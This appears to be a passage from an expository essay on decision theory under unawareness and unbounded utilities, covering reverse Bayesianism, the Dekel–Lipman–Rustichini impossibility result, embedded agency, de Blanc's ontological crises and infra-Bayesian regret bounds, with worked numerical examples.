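| Value she gives the contract in the cell | Added to expected utility | After the fee | Decision |
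|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.02 | Refuse |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 40, as if the game stopped after 40 tosses | 0.04 | 0.02 | Accept |
| 1,023, as if it stopped after 1,023 tosses | 1.023 | 1.003 | Accept |

The average payoff in this cell is infinite, so no finite value is correct. Any value above 20 leads her to accept this contract, but whatever finite value she assigns, she will refuse some contract with a higher fee that she would accept if she allowed for more tosses. If the cell instead contains the game with alternating wins and losses, she can't even tell whether its value is positive or negative.

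If her utilities were bounded, she could put an upper limit on the error without knowing what the cell contains. If they all lie between 0 and 1, a cell with probability 0.001 can change the difference in expected utility between two acts by at most 0.001. She can ignore the cell unless the acts are nearly equal in value.

### Doubt and unawareness

An agent who gives "something else" a probability of 0.001 recognizes that her list of possibilities may be incomplete. Another agent might have no such catch-all and no idea that anything is missing. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without further evidence or reflection. An agent can therefore be unaware of a possibility because she is absent-minded or because nobody has thought of it yet.

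They give the example of a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that might eat the prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun parts of Australia. Her table has one state in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't. She hasn't considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Australians did release such a moth in the 1920s, and it destroyed the cactus, but some of the country's other experiments with biological pest control ended badly.

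Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that we can't represent this kind of ignorance just by adding the missing state to an ordinary model. One of their examples is a man having a house built who fails to foresee that city regulations forbid the driveway he wants. They make three assumptions about unawareness:

- If he is unaware of an event, he doesn't know that it is true, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.
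- He never knows that he is unaware of a particular event.
- If he is unaware of an event, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Most models also assume the agent always knows that one of the model's states is actual. Together, these assumptions imply that he is never unaware of anything.

To see why, suppose he is unaware of the regulations, and let N be the proposition that he doesn't know he is unaware of them. By the second assumption, N is true in every state. The model treats propositions that are true in the same states as the same event, so knowing N is the same as knowing that one of the states is actual, which he does know. But by the third assumption he is unaware of his own unawareness, so by the first he doesn't know N, which is a contradiction.

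Weakening the assumption about what the agent always knows doesn't help much. Suppose only that he knows one of the states is actual whenever he is aware of at least one event. Dekel and colleagues show that if he is then unaware of anything, he is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to treating states as both the modeler's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent has never thought of the regulations, the states he considers should leave open whether the regulations exist. They show that adding such incomplete states can avoid the contradiction. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a more general model in which several people can be unaware of different things.

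The theorem is about possibilities that an agent fails to foresee, not ones they know about but don't understand. If someone had asked a doctor in the 1940s what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, so the first assumption wouldn't apply.

### Adding a state to the model

If an unaware agent's table can't contain the missing state, we can represent her discovery as a change from one table to another. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose an updating rule that preserves the old states' relative probabilities. If two states have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and she gives a newly discovered state 0.1, the old ones fall to 0.54 and 0.36, so the first is still 1.5 times as likely as the second. The rule doesn't determine how probable the new state should be.

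It also doesn't say how good or bad the new outcomes are. Suppose act f pays 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, while act g always pays 5. Before the discovery, f is worth 6 and g is worth 5. If f leads to an outcome worth x in the new state and g leads to one worth y, their new expected utilities are

EU(f) = 5.4 + 0.1x and EU(g) = 4.5 + 0.1y

As long as x and y lie in the old range from 0 to 10, g becomes better only if y exceeds x by more than 9. Outside that range, a single discovery can outweigh everything she knew before. For example, if x is −100, f is now worth −4.6.

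An agent's old preferences don't limit the utility of a new outcome, so an upper limit on utility in her old decision table needn't hold in the next one. Karni and Vierø assume that her ranking of gambles with known probabilities doesn't depend on which acts she is considering, so gambles over the old outcomes keep their order. But she has to make new comparisons to find the utility of a new outcome. Suppose the old worst outcome is worth 0 and the old best is worth 10. If she is indifferent between getting the old best for certain and a gamble with a one-in-fifty chance of the new outcome and the old worst otherwise, the new outcome is worth 500.

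An agent's expected utility can keep growing even if every table she uses is finite. Suppose she plays the St Petersburg game and becomes aware of one more possible toss at a time. She divides all the probability among the tosses she knows about, always making each half as likely as the one before. This satisfies Karni and Vierø's rule.

| Tosses she knows about | Largest prize | Probability of the latest one added | Expected utility |
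|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/7 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/1,023 | 10.01 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | about 10^-12 | 40.00 |

At every stage, the agent's model has finitely many states and her utility function is bounded, but her expected utility has no upper limit over the whole series of discoveries. To anticipate this, she would need to know in advance what sort of thing she will discover.

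Discoveries can also change an agent's beliefs about the old states. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule some of them out. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't always require keeping the ratios between the old states' probabilities. In one of their examples, you see your partner entering your best friend's house after saying she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests a possibility you hadn't considered, that they are planning a surprise party for you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, because the party would explain what you saw.

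A defender of the rule could reply that it doesn't apply to the old propositions because their meanings have changed. Steele and Stefánsson think this reply is ad hoc and makes the rule much less interesting. The rule seems reasonable when a new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, but the agent has to judge whether it does.

### Planning for unknown possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can understand a cell that stands for absolutely every possibility she has missed, since she would need some idea of the complete set. But she can suspect that she has left something out and represent it with a less ambitious cell, which they mark "??". They compare this to an ordinary but vague cell such as "some unusual road incident occurs", which a cyclist can take into account without listing collisions and swooping magpies separately.

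Their main example is a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She prefers to go ahead given each event she can describe, but she may still refuse because of events she can't describe. Suppose going ahead is better by 10 in each of the listed events, which have a total probability of 0.95. If she maximizes expected utility and refuses, she must expect going ahead to be worse by more than 190 in the "??" cell, which has the remaining probability of 0.05.

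If her utilities all lay between 0 and 100, no belief about that cell could justify refusing. But if her utility had no lower limit, she could justify refusing even if she gave the cell a probability of one in a million, provided she expected going ahead to be worse there by about 10 million. We can't tell from her refusal alone whether she thinks unknown dangers are likely, or unlikely but enormous.

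Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to agents who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. We can infer from an agent's choices how likely she thinks such discoveries are and what utility she assigns to the unimaginable outcomes, which may not exist. Caution about new technologies is then compatible with expected utility. But the theory requires the unknown to have a finite value, and the contract with the hidden St Petersburg gamble doesn't have one.

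### Agents smaller than their environment

An agent that is part of the world it models cannot avoid some gaps in its model. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic because they stand outside their environment and exchange only actions and perceptions with it. A dualistic agent has to be larger than the environment it models, whereas an embedded agent is smaller than its environment and made of similar parts. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four areas, one of which is how such an agent can represent the world.

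Even a world with just one bit outside the agent's memory has twice as many possible states as that memory can distinguish, so the agent can't fully record which state the world is in.

Even unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee that an agent's hypotheses include the true environment. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but no program can approximate AIXI itself this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, the true environment isn't one of its hypotheses. Guarantees that assume the true environment is included then don't apply.

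One such guarantee is the earlier limit of 100 mistakes for a pattern with a 100-bit program. Without a true hypothesis, an agent may never learn even an obvious pattern. If she considers only hypotheses in which a coin's tosses are independent, but the coin alternates between heads and tails, her probability for heads will stay close to one half forever.

### Translating utilities into a new model

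An agent faces an ontological crisis when its new model lacks the things its utility function refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a solution that works when the old and new models both have finitely many states. The agent translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and each old state into a distribution over new ones. It chooses both translations so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible, predicting the same movements between states and the same observations. It measures the errors with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities its translation assigns to them.

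In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. The best translation his program found in ten runs matches each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divides the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end.

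If the agent had valued the four positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same translation would value the five positions at 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Each new utility is an average of old ones, so none can fall outside the old range. This prevents a discovery from outweighing everything else, but it may misrepresent what the agent cares about. If the agent valued distance from the left end and then found out that the corridor had a thousand positions, the best position would still be worth at most 3.

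De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models or changes to the agent's sensors. An agent like AIXI avoids the problem because its possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes, but de Blanc objects that a reward signal is only a proxy for what the agent's designers care about.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

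Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every even-numbered coin toss lands heads and leave the odd-numbered tosses unspecified. It includes every distribution that fits this description, so it can be true even if the odd tosses follow a sequence that no program can generate. An agent that wins 1 point for each correct guess can use this hypothesis to guarantee an average of at least 1/2 per toss by guessing heads on every even toss.

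The agent evaluates each act by its worst expected utility in the set. Suppose she trusts an ordinary distribution with probability 0.999 and has no idea what happens otherwise. If the lowest possible utility is m, the worst case for any act A is

0.999 · EU(A) + 0.001 · m

The last term is the same for every act, so it doesn't affect her choice. She refuses the contract that costs 0.02, because nothing in the states she has listed makes up for the fee. This works even if utility has no upper limit, as long as the distribution she trusts gives each act a finite expected utility. But if utility has no lower limit, every act has a worst case of −∞, and she can't choose between them.

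*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies how well an agent can learn with hypotheses of this kind. Each model assigns a set of distributions to each decision, and an adversary can pick any distribution from the set based on everything that has happened so far. Regret is how much the agent loses by not knowing from the start which model is correct. The agent still needs a correct model among her hypotheses, but this is much easier to achieve when a model can leave some things unspecified.

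The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which sets of models the agent can learn at a power-law rate. They also improve on earlier bounds for two special cases, one of which is reinforcement learning with a small table of states. The analysis doesn't cover how much computation the agent would need.

Guarantees like these depend on a limit on payoffs. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, where one does nothing and the other reduces the agent's payoff by L. Whatever rule she uses for her first press, at least one arrangement of the buttons gives her a one-half or greater chance of pressing the harmful one. Her expected regret in that arrangement is at least L/2, even if she never makes another mistake. If her hypotheses include such buttons for every value of L, no finite bound on regret holds for all of them.
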